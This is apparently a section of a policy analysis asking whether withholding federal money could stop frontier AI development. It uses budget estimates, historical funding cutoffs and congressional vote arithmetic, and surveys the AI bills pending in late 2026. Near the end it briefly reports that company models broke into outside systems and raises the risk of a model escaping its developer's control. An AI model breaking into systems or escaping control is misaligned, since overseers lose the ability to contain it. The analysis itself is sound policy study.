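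The government's hostility may have cost Anthropic more than the lost contracts did. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. A private customer with military contracts of its own might well hesitate to buy from a company that the Pentagon calls a risk, but Congress cannot cause that hesitation by refusing an appropriation.

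Federal agencies also rent ordinary computing from the cloud providers. The largest military cloud contract, which the Pentagon awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, has a ceiling of $9 billion and runs until 2028. Other agencies have their own arrangements, and the intelligence agencies keep some of theirs secret. NASA and the Pentagon are also important customers for SpaceX's rockets, so withdrawing that money could indirectly limit its AI work. But SpaceX raised $75 billion from its public share sale in June, so it would have other ways to pay for computers.

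### Research money and chip plants

In July 2026 the White House promised $5 billion for AI in scientific research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall. It will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. Most of this is likely to help scientists use AI, and little of it will pay for building the most capable models. Federal grants have helped train many of the people who now work at the labs, but cutting those grants today would affect the supply of researchers only after several years.

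Chip subsidies are larger. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and equip chip plants in the United States, including money for Intel that the government later exchanged for shares. Spread over five years, that is $7.8 billion a year. Officials had committed most of it by January 2025, so much less remains for Congress to take back. The plants also make chips for cars, phones and weapons, and TSMC still makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan.

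Chip makers can also claim a federal tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25 to 35 per cent of the cost of a new plant. A company that spends $10 billion on a plant can take up to $3.5 billion off its taxes. The credit has no overall limit, so it may well cost the government more than the grants. It is hard to say how much of the credit helps AI.

About three dozen states also help by exempting data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the state legislature's audit commission, and the cost has probably risen a good deal since. These exemptions may matter more to a data centre's budget than anything the federal government does. But the money would otherwise have gone to state treasuries, so Congress cannot withdraw it by refusing appropriations, and the public share as defined here excludes it.

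### The immediate write-off

A company normally has to deduct the cost of a server from its taxable profits over a standard five-year schedule. The 2025 tax law lets it deduct the whole cost at once. The total deduction is the same either way, but a deduction today is worth more than one several years from now.

Suppose a company buys $100 of servers, pays tax at 21 per cent and discounts future money at 8 per cent a year.

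| Tax year | Deduction on the standard schedule | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $32.00 | $29.63 |
| 3 | $19.20 | $16.46 |
| 4 | $11.52 | $9.14 |
| 5 | $11.52 | $8.47 |
| 6 | $5.76 | $3.92 |
| Total | $100.00 | $87.62 |

Deducting everything at once is worth $100 in deductions instead of $87.62. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the gain is

($100 − $87.62) × 0.21 ≈ $2.60.

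Applied to the whole $730 billion, this comes to about $19 billion. The true figure must be lower, because buildings, land and equipment installed abroad generally do not qualify. At Alphabet, servers and networking equipment made up only about 65 per cent of the third quarter's spending on technical infrastructure.

The calculation may understate the help to a company that is short of cash. With the immediate write-off, $100 of servers cuts this year's tax bill by $21, compared with $4.20 on the standard schedule. The Treasury is in effect lending the company the $16.80 difference without interest. On $730 billion of spending, the loan would be $123 billion. That figure is again far too high, but even half of it would about equal the four companies' free cash flow over the past year. If Congress ended the write-off, the companies would have to borrow more for a while or build more slowly.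 Companies this profitable could probably borrow the money, at a cost of roughly $2.60 per $100 of servers if they paid 8 per cent interest.

Congress would have to change the tax law to end a tax break for an AI company. The company keeps the money it saves rather than receiving it from the Treasury, so an appropriations committee cannot withhold it.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

Counting dollars arguably misses the most important public support. If investors believe the government would rescue a large AI company, they will lend to it more cheaply, and the public carries part of the risk before the Treasury has spent anything. If that belief lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point, the company would save $1 billion a year.

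OpenAI gave this objection some support in November 2025. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop" (a promise to cover losses) could help finance chip purchases by making loans cheaper. After a hostile reaction, Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other companies would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

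The dispute ended without a guarantee, but OpenAI had sought other public help. Altman said it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip plants. In a letter to the White House the month before, the company had also asked for the chip makers' tax credit to cover AI data centres and servers. With that credit, the public share would no longer be small. At a rate of 35 per cent, the credit would cost the Treasury $35 billion on $100 billion of qualifying spending, nearly twice the highest estimate for the write-off on all $730 billion.

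Sacks's statement does not bind a future president facing a financial crisis, and investors know this. OpenAI's difficulty in raising money a year later might suggest that they do not expect a rescue, but it is weak evidence, since governments usually protect lenders and let shareholders take the losses. Congress might have some power here, because a new loan guarantee normally needs an appropriation to cover its expected cost, so a rescue could well require a vote. The Federal Reserve can make emergency loans without a vote, but since 2010 it has had to offer them broadly and cannot design them to save a single company. Refusing a rescue could bankrupt a lab that was already failing, but it would not restrain one that was doing well.

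### What Congress could withdraw

The estimates below are deliberately too high. They assume that the government spends up to the ceiling on every contract, and they count the whole military cloud contract and the whole research pledge in a single year. This allows for contracts that are secret or hard to trace.

| Federal support | Highest plausible amount in a year | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
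| Pentagon contracts with four AI labs | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Cloud contracts | $9 billion | 1.2% |
| AI research | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| Chip plant grants | $7.8 billion | 1.1% |
| Immediate write-off | $19 billion | 2.6% |
| Total | $41.6 billion | 5.7% |

If Congress withdrew all of this support and nobody replaced any of it, frontier AI would lose at most about 6 per cent of its funding. A funding cutoff would not affect the write-off, so it would remove at most about 3 per cent. The real public share is probably lower still, because most of the cloud contracts, research money and chip grants pay for other things.

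The estimated share could be too low for two reasons. If only half of the companies' capital spending is for AI, the share rises to about 9 per cent. The table also omits the chip makers' tax credit. If that cost $20 billion a year and all of it helped AI, the share of the full $730 billion would be about 8 per cent. Even at these higher shares, frontier AI would not depend on the Treasury as the Manhattan Project did.

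If spending keeps growing at its present rate of 84 per cent a year, it would make up for a 6 per cent cut in about five weeks.

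## What happens to research when public money is withdrawn

The estimate that frontier AI would lose at most about 6 per cent of its funding assumes that nobody would replace the money Congress withdrew. In the past, some research projects ended within days of losing their public money, while others found new funders. Embryonic stem cell research may even have ended up with more money than it would otherwise have had.

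When Congress withdraws everything, an activity loses the public share of its budget times the fraction that nobody replaces:

*s* × (1 − *r*).

If the Treasury provides only 2 per cent of an activity's money and nobody replaces it (*r* = 0), funding falls by 0.02 × (1 − 0) = 0.02, or 2 per cent. The replacement rate hardly matters here, because the activity keeps at least 98 per cent of its money. When the public share is large, the activity's survival depends on the replacement rate, which nobody can know for certain until after the vote.

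### The supersonic airliner

The supersonic transport, or SST, is the closest past case to AI because it was supposed to make money. President John F. Kennedy proposed it in June 1963 as an American rival to Concorde, the airliner Britain and France were developing. Kennedy told Congress that the government would pay no more than $750 million and that the manufacturers would pay at least 25 per cent of the development cost. The manufacturers thought their share was too high, and the government's share later grew to 90 per cent, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*.

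In principle the companies could have raised all the money themselves. But Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, thinks there was never any prospect of that. The aircraft would cost too much, the technical problems were too uncertain, and the airlines were still busy buying ordinary jets. There was also the sonic boom. The government sent fighters over Oklahoma City every day for six months in 1964, and by the end about a quarter of the residents felt they could not live with the noise. Boeing, which won the contract for the airframe, thought it could sell as many as 1,200 aircraft, but only 500 if they had to stay over the ocean. At $40 million each, the restriction would cost

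(1,200 − 500) × $40 million = $28 billion

in lost sales.

Officials still described the federal money as a loan. They said Boeing would pay a royalty on each aircraft, and the Treasury would recover its investment by the 300th sale and be a billion dollars ahead after 500. Senator William Proxmire replied that if the loan was so profitable, Boeing should borrow from its banks, as it had for the 747.

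This was a good argument because the 747 is almost a controlled comparison. In 1966 the same company raised $420 million by selling shares and debt, arranged a $400 million line of credit, and got airlines to pay half the price of each 747 before delivery. Private capital was therefore available for a very large and risky airliner when customers wanted it badly enough.

Congress turned against the supersonic transport (SST) slowly. In May 1970 the House voted 176 to 163 to keep funding it, and in December the Senate voted 52 to 41 to stop. Economists had attacked the aircraft's prospects, and scientists were warning about noise and damage to the ozone layer. One scientist told Congress that 500 SSTs could cause 10,000 cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. His theory of how this would happen collapsed within months, but another scientist soon proposed a different one. By 1971 opinion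 polls showed that more than 85 per cent of the public opposed the aircraft. That March the House voted 215 to 204 against it, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46, refusing the $134 million the project needed to reach the end of the financial year. NZPA-Reuter reported that the government had already spent $864 million and would have needed about $350 million more after that year to finish and test two prototypes.

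These votes left anyone free to build the aircraft, but Boeing's programme head told a reporter, "We are out of the S.S.T." William Magruder, who ran the programme for the government, was waiting to hear from a committee of banks but thought the private sector was unlikely to respond "in view of the Senate's action". The next day his deputy said the government was not negotiating with any banks (The Press, *Bid to save aviation jobs*, 1971). A Japanese trading company inquired, but nobody made an offer. In May the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving the project (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971).

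The replacement rate was zero, but the timing may have made the aircraft look less attractive than it was. The 747 had nearly bankrupted Boeing, whose debt to its banks reached $1.2 billion, then a record for any company. A healthier Boeing might have paid to finish the prototypes, but it probably would not have paid for production, which was much more expensive, with a ban on flights over land in prospect. Magruder's remark also suggests that the vote may have discouraged lenders. A bank willing to lend to a government-backed project might well refuse one that the Senate had just rejected, so withdrawing public money can reduce the amount of private money available to replace it.

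The SST also shows a limit of the formula, which measures money rather than work. With a public share of 90 per cent and no replacement, the project lost 90 per cent of its budget, but the work stopped completely because the remaining tenth was not enough to build an airliner. Private investors eventually returned to the idea. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025, almost 54 years after the Senate vote.

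### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a planned particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas. Congress ended the project in October 1993, after the government had spent $2 billion and built about a fifth of it. Negotiators from the two chambers used the $640 million that the Clinton administration wanted for construction that year to shut the project down instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993).

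The decisive House vote against the collider was 282 to 143 (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993). Less than three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 57 to 42 to set aside a proposal to end the project (Voteview, *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296*, 1993). Much of the opposition was about the budget. Of the 113 first-term House members who voted, 81 opposed the collider, and AIP notes that many had won their seats by promising to cut government spending.

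Private investors had no reason to rescue the Superconducting Super Collider, because finishing it would have cost about another $9 billion and physicists would have published its findings about particles for anyone to read. Texas had pledged $1 billion to the project but did not take over the rest. The money saved did not go to other American physics. According to APS's *October 1993*, the biggest beneficiary of the cancellation was the Large Hadron Collider, a European machine that American physicists lobbied to join. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

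Congress therefore stopped the machine but only delayed the research. Members who wanted to save money lost little by this. A legislature that thought the discovery itself was dangerous would have delayed it by some years, until other governments paid for it.

### Embryos and fertility clinics

From 1975, federal rules required an ethics board to review any proposal for government-funded research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory. The government let the board lapse in 1980, so nobody could approve the research. Congress removed the review requirement in 1993, but in January 1996 it adopted the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a spending rider that bars the Department of Health and Human Services from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or research that destroys them. Congress has renewed the rider every year since.

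Fertility treatment grew despite the lack of federal money. The first American IVF baby was born in Virginia in December 1981, and IVF now accounts for more than 90,000 births a year in the United States, over 2 per cent of the total. Patients pay for most of this, often more than $15,000 for each attempt, and clinics have developed many of their techniques while treating them. Calculating a replacement rate makes little sense here because the Treasury had paid for so little to begin with.

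Withdrawing public money probably changed what researchers studied. People will pay much more for help having a child than for research into why most embryos fail to develop, so private money went more readily to fertility treatment than to basic science.

For three decades, the amendment has kept taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, which was the main concern of many of its supporters. A legislature that fears an accident or a weapon needs to do more than withhold public money, because the danger is the same whoever funds the research.

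### California and stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, isolated stem cells from human embryos. These cells can develop into almost any tissue, but obtaining them meant destroying the embryo. Thomson did the work with private money, in a laboratory separate from his federally funded research.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Only about 20 of them proved usable. The biologist Douglas Melton used money from Harvard and private foundations to create 17 more, and gave them to other researchers. Universities that worked on both old and new lines often bought duplicate equipment to avoid using federally funded equipment on the new cells, so a private dollar bought somewhat less research than a federal one.

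The largest response came from California. In November 2004, 59 per cent of its voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, was then spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. California had promised, on average,

$300 million ÷ $24 million ≈ 12

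times as much. The comparison flatters California, because its money also paid for buildings and for work on other kinds of stem cells, and lawsuits delayed the sale of most of the bonds until 2007. Nobody knows what the NIH would have spent without Bush's restriction. But after President Barack Obama lifted it in 2009, the agency spent well under $200 million a year on these cells for several years, so California may have more than replaced the missing money by itself. A replacement rate above 1 means that a cutoff increases total spending.

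The restriction probably helped bring this about. Supporters of Proposition 71 campaigned on the need to make up for federal limits, and patients' groups had a clear grievance to organise around. Bush's decision seems to have raised the replacement rate, whereas the Senate's vote against the SST may have lowered it, presumably because many people hoped to benefit from stem cells and few expected ever to fly on an SST.

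### Rules that come with federal money

Research that continues after losing public money can end up with less oversight, because many American research rules apply only to people who take federal money. The best known is the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in experiments that federal agencies carry out or support. It generally requires researchers to get informed consent and the approval of a review board. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, but a company that experiments on people for other purposes may not be covered by either.

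In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, without asking them individually, to test whether seeing fewer cheerful or gloomy posts would affect their mood. The journal that published the results later acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

Congress's control over funding also failed to reach private embryo research. In the late 1990s, doctors at a New Jersey clinic added material from donors' eggs to the eggs of infertile women, and some of the resulting children carried DNA from three people. Because the doctors didn't need a federal grant, they didn't need federal review. American clinics stopped only after the FDA told them in 2001 that they needed its permission. Congress has since used this permit requirement, through a rider, to block the editing of embryos.

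Biology is unusually dependent on federal money. Most federal rules on laboratory safety bind researchers only through the terms of their grants and contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which by statute requires anyone who holds certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government. A 2023 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific found that roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector, though nobody knows how much of that research is dangerous.

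On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). These experiments can make a virus more harmful or help it spread between mammals. The executive branch imposed the pause, not Congress, so it was a funding cutoff only in a loose sense. Officials stopped the work under federal contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause, according to a U.S. government explanation. They also asked scientists without federal money to join in, but could not make them. The government expected to adopt a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017.

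There is little sign that companies rushed to take over these experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes them as a small portion of federal research, paid for mainly by one of the National Institutes of Health. They also offered no obvious profit. The pause may therefore have worked quite well, though mainly because few other funders wanted to pay for the work.

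A later dispute showed that federal review could depend on where an experiment's money came from. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron coronavirus with an earlier strain. When the NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment beforehand, the university replied that it had paid for the work itself and had no duty to tell the agency. A university committee and the city's health authorities had approved the experiment.

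### The 2025 order on biological research

President Trump tried to close this gap in May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research conducted without federal funding. Earlier policies had not covered privately funded work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out. Officials had until 1 November 2025 to produce the strategy and propose legislation wherever the executive lacked the authority to carry it out.

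The order also used institutions' existing federal funding as leverage. Institutions that received it would have to report dangerous research that others paid for, as far as the law allowed. Grants would contain new terms, and an institution that broke them could lose its current funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. For a university that depends on NIH grants, this is a serious threat even if the experiment has a private sponsor.

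The replacement policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would require "additional statutory action", and privately funded work is left to an interagency working group. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report annually on potentially dangerous research that has other sponsors. Institutions without such money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The policy warns that failing to do so might affect their chances of federal funding later, but this matters little to a company that never intends to apply.

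ASM, a society of microbiologists, complained that the policy binding federal grantees defines the prohibited research too broadly and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. If ASM is right, the policy may stop some useful public research without restricting dangerous private research.

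In November 2026 the White House issued a second policy under the order, requiring federal grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. It has the same limit. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls for Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and reports that major American DNA companies support such a law. Eighteen months after Trump's order, the government knew how to find out about some privately funded research but still needed a statute to stop it.

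### Total Information Awareness

Replacement money can also come from elsewhere in the government. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a programme to develop software that would search travel, financial and other records for signs of terrorist plots. Its director, John Poindexter, had been national security adviser during the secret arms sales to Iran. The programme alarmed people in both parties, and in September 2003 Congress ended its funding in the defence appropriations law.

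The same law made an exception for counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex, as long as the government used them abroad or against people who were not US citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the programme's most important projects had continued under new names, with money from a research office linked to the National Security Agency. He also reported that the new managers had dropped the programme's research on protecting privacy.

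Congress had written the exception, so it would be unfair to describe this simply as the executive defying Congress. But most of the public thought the programme was over, and most members of Congress would have had trouble finding out how much of it continued. All of the funding remained public throughout, with classified accounts replacing some of the money that was withdrawn. The part that ended seems to have been the work that might have reassured critics.

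### Why some projects found new money

Expected profit influenced private funders most. Airlines paid in advance for the 747, and patients paid for IVF, but nobody could sell the results of the Super Collider. Profit was not essential, though. California's voters and Harvard's donors paid for stem cell research mainly because they hoped it would cure people.

The more research costs, the fewer organisations can replace the public money. A foundation can pay for a stem cell laboratory, but very few organisations could have found $9 billion for a collider in 1993. A large project can also fail if a funder replaces most of the money but not all of it, whereas a field of many small laboratories shrinks.

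Legal risk can deter private investment even when there is a market. The prospect of a ban on supersonic flights over land removed more than half of Boeing's expected sales. The lack of federal money hindered embryo research far less than a federal ban would have, because clinics could still legally sell their services.

The effect of public opposition is harder to predict. Opposition helped end the SST program, but private money flowed to embryo research despite strong and persistent opposition. Most of the public opposed the SST, while stem cell research had a large and determined group of supporters. Opposition probably discourages private funders from replacing public money mainly when it threatens sales or seems likely to lead to a ban.

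### What this means for frontier AI

On most of these points frontier AI resembles the 747 more than the SST, above all because it has paying customers. Its cost would be a serious obstacle for almost any other technology, but its private funders are unusually rich. The Super Collider's $11 billion is about $25 billion in today's money, and the four largest builders of data centres spend that much in about eleven days. Private funders could therefore easily replace the small public share of AI's funding if they wanted to.

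A funding cutoff would have the best chance of working if it frightened investors, as the Senate's vote may have frightened the SST's bankers. If investors took the cutoff as a sign that Congress was about to ban or heavily restrict frontier AI, the effect could be much larger than the formula suggests. But they would be reacting to the expected law, and would probably relax if none followed. Investors gave Anthropic another $65 billion within months of the president's order that federal agencies stop using its products.

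A cutoff could do more damage to government-funded safety work than to AI development as a whole. Suppose that of every $100 spent on AI, companies spend $98 on building and selling models and the Treasury spends $2 on independent testing. If Congress withdrew the $2 and nobody replaced it, total spending would fall by 2 per cent and independent testing by 100 per cent. This example is simplified, since companies and charities also pay for safety research. But independent testing earns little profit, so private money would probably replace a smaller share of lost public funding for testing than for model development.

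The comparison with biology is weak. Stem cell researchers and virologists depended on federal grants, so a change in federal policy could move their work beyond the reach of federal rules. Most frontier AI work was never subject to such rules, so a cutoff would free it from little. For the same reason, the method of the 2025 order would work poorly for AI. A university that runs a single privately funded experiment could lose all its other grants. An AI company that gets less than 1 per cent of its revenue from the government can give up that money and keep its secrets.

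A virologist can do a dangerous experiment in one laboratory on a small budget, and the government may not know the laboratory exists. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and which only a few companies can afford. A law that applied regardless of who paid would probably be easier to enforce against those companies than against every private laboratory in the country.

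## Who has to act to stop a programme

Congress would first have to pass such a law, which takes many more people than refusing to pay for something. That is because, if Congress does nothing, a programme on annual appropriations ends when its money runs out, while a private company carries on.

Legislative deadlock helps opponents of a public programme, who need only prevent an agreement to fund it, but hurts opponents of a private one, who have to build an agreement to stop it.

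### Counting the votes

If all 435 representatives vote, a bill needs 218 of them to pass the House. In the Senate, 51 of the 100 members are enough to pass it, but the rules normally require 60 to end debate, so 41 senators can block a vote indefinitely. The president must then sign the bill. If the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators.

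An appropriation and a ban face the same hurdles, but opposite sides have to clear them.

| | Public programme that needs new money | Private activity |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | It ends | It continues |
| Enough to stop it | 218 representatives; or 41 senators; or the president with 146 representatives or 34 senators | 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president; or 290 representatives and 67 senators |
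| Enough to keep it going | 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president; or 290 representatives and 67 senators | 218 representatives; or 41 senators; or the president with 146 representatives or 34 senators |

So 41 people can refuse money to a public AI programme, while banning a private one takes at least 279.

The Senate voted to keep funding the Superconducting Super Collider, but the House voted against it and prevailed, so the project ended. If a company had paid for the project, the same split would have let it continue, because Congress can't pass a law banning a project unless both chambers agree.

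A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each want to stop an activity with probability *p*, and each decides independently. A public programme ends if any of them refuses, and a private activity ends only if all three agree:

public: 1 − (1 − *p*)³

private: *p*³

If *p* is 0.2, the public programme ends 49 per cent of the time and the private activity less than 1 per cent. These figures assume that the three decide independently, which is unrealistic because party loyalty makes them more likely to agree. If they always agreed, both activities would end with probability *p* and the default outcome would make no difference. The default matters most under divided government, or on questions that split the parties internally.

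Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, is an exception to the 60-vote rule. It limits debate, so a bare majority of the Senate can pass a bill and 41 senators cannot block it. The 2025 tax law, which included about $150 billion for defence, passed this way by 51 votes to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

A ban on training AI models would be hard to pass through reconciliation. Senators can object to any provision in a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and a ban's effect probably would be. A tax on the computers used for training might survive that objection. A party with narrow control of the Senate can therefore fund or tax AI more easily than it can ban it.

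### Why one chamber cannot keep a veto

Congress might try to get around this arithmetic by passing a law that lets companies train new models unless the House or the Senate objects. It used to write many laws that gave the executive a power but let one chamber veto its use. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Justice Powell (1983), who agreed with the result but worried about the ruling's breadth, noted that they stood in "literally hundreds" of statutes going back to the 1930s.

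Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such a decision. In December 1975, three days before its deadline, the House passed a resolution overruling the suspensions for Chadha and five other people. It held no debate and recorded no vote, and members did not have a printed text.

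The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the House had legislated by changing his legal rights, and that legislation has to pass both chambers and go to the president. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in only four cases: the House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try them, confirm appointments and approve treaties.

Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the ruling left Congress to either write impossibly detailed laws or hand power to the executive without keeping a check on it. He had a point, but the facts of the case weaken the argument for the one-chamber veto. A year earlier, the sponsor of the resolution had assured a colleague that a similar resolution confirmed what the Attorney General intended, when it did the opposite.

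Congress has since relied on resolutions that both chambers pass and the president can veto. In 2019 it passed three against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, the Senate failed to override him, and the sales went ahead.

The ruling does not affect a chamber's power to refuse an appropriation, because a chamber that declines to pass a bill has not legislated. Annual funding therefore gives each chamber a power over public programmes that Congress cannot simply reserve over private ones. To create a similar power, Congress would first have to make the private activity depend on a permit that expires.

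### Why refusing money is harder than it looks

The table assumes that Congress votes on each programme separately, which it seldom does. It divides most annual spending into twelve bills and often combines several of those into one. Forty-one senators who blocked the defence bill to stop one Pentagon AI project would also block soldiers' pay. They could instead offer an amendment to remove the project, but any programme in a bill that Congress has to pass continues by default unless a majority votes to remove it.

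Opponents of private AI can use the same kind of bill by trying to attach a ban to the annual defence policy act, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. They would still need the leaders of both chambers to tolerate the ban and a president unwilling to veto the whole act over it.

Stopgap bills also weaken Congress's power to refuse funding. Congress last finished all its regular spending bills on time in 1996. When it is late, it usually passes a stopgap, a temporary law that keeps existing programmes going at roughly the previous year's rate. After the Senate voted to stop the supersonic airliner in December 1970, Senator Proxmire filibustered a compromise that would have funded it for the rest of the financial year. He won only a stopgap that funded the project until the end of March, when both chambers voted it down. But stopgaps tend to forbid new programmes, so they protect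 established projects much more than proposed ones.

Congress makes some money available for several years. The Pentagon generally has two years to commit its research funds, three for most equipment and five for warships. The defence money in the 2025 tax law remains available until September 2029. A later Congress can take such money back only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Stopping a programme that has several years of funds therefore takes the same votes as stopping a private company's, at least until the funds run out.

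Unobligated balances have a similar effect, as they did when the 1944 appropriations act combined old money for the atomic bomb with new. In October 2025, when a funding dispute had closed much of the government, the administration used about $8 billion of unspent research money to pay soldiers. This cost the senators blocking the spending bill some of their leverage, without any vote in Congress.

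Members are also reluctant to defund anything the executive calls vital to security. In May 2007 the Iraq war was unpopular and Democrats controlled both chambers. President George W. Bush vetoed a war spending bill because it contained a timetable for withdrawal, and the House fell well short of overriding him. Two weeks later only 29 senators voted to advance Russell Feingold's proposal to end most funding for the war. Congress then gave Bush the money without the timetable.

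Public funding might not make frontier AI easy to stop. Congress cancelled the Super Collider and the supersonic airliner, but neither had much to do with defence. President Trump already describes AI as a race with China, and told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president who was running the project would presumably say so even more often, and most members of Congress would probably vote for the money.

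An annual budget is also slow. Companies release new models every few months, so money that Congress approved in October might pay for two or three generations of models before members voted again. If one of those models alarmed them in January, they would have to pass a law to withdraw the money early.

Refusing funds is therefore a strong check on a new civilian programme that has few supporters and needs money every year. Stopping an established military programme this way may take nearly as large a coalition as banning private AI work, because the programme can draw on unspent money from earlier years. A government AI project would be easiest to stop in its first year.

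### The bills before Congress

Companies pay for frontier AI, so from the start its opponents in Congress need a coalition large enough to pass a law. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law to license, pause or stop the training of frontier models, though members had proposed several.

| Measure | Sponsors | Main effect | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development until a new department sets rules | Unveiled 23 September |
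| AI Safety Board bill | Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz | Sets binding standards and gives a board access to models 45 days before release | Attempt at immediate passage failed on 29 September |
| Shutdown bill | Senator John Kennedy | Makes developers build in a way to shut systems down | No vote scheduled in mid-September |
| Catastrophic risk bill | Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar | Not settled | Still in negotiation in late September |
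| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires a licence before release | Announced by early December |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Lets a regulator test advanced models and block dangerous ones | Discussion draft in early December |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Same basic structure as the SAFE AI Act, with fewer detailed requirements | Revised by early December |

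Only the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly stop training. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and systems that show warning signs such as an ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the new department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one.

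Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, regard the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as the most comprehensive proposals so far. Those two and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. But the MONITOR Act requires a licence to release a model, so a company could apparently train one and use it internally without a licence. The licence would not help much if a model escaped its developer's control or a thief stole it before release.

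The FRONTIER Act is an example of how slowly a bill can move. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In December, the bill's sponsor was still revising it.

### A stalled Congress

In September 2026, the House was about to leave for a recess lasting until early November, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development and several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to act before the elections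 "essentially shut".

Few members of Congress defended the delay. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", Warner said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Republican Senator Rick Scott pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget, and asked why anyone expected it to pass AI legislation.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. These are reasonable things to argue about, and Cruz was working on his own bill. But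 the companies remained free to train their models while senators argued.

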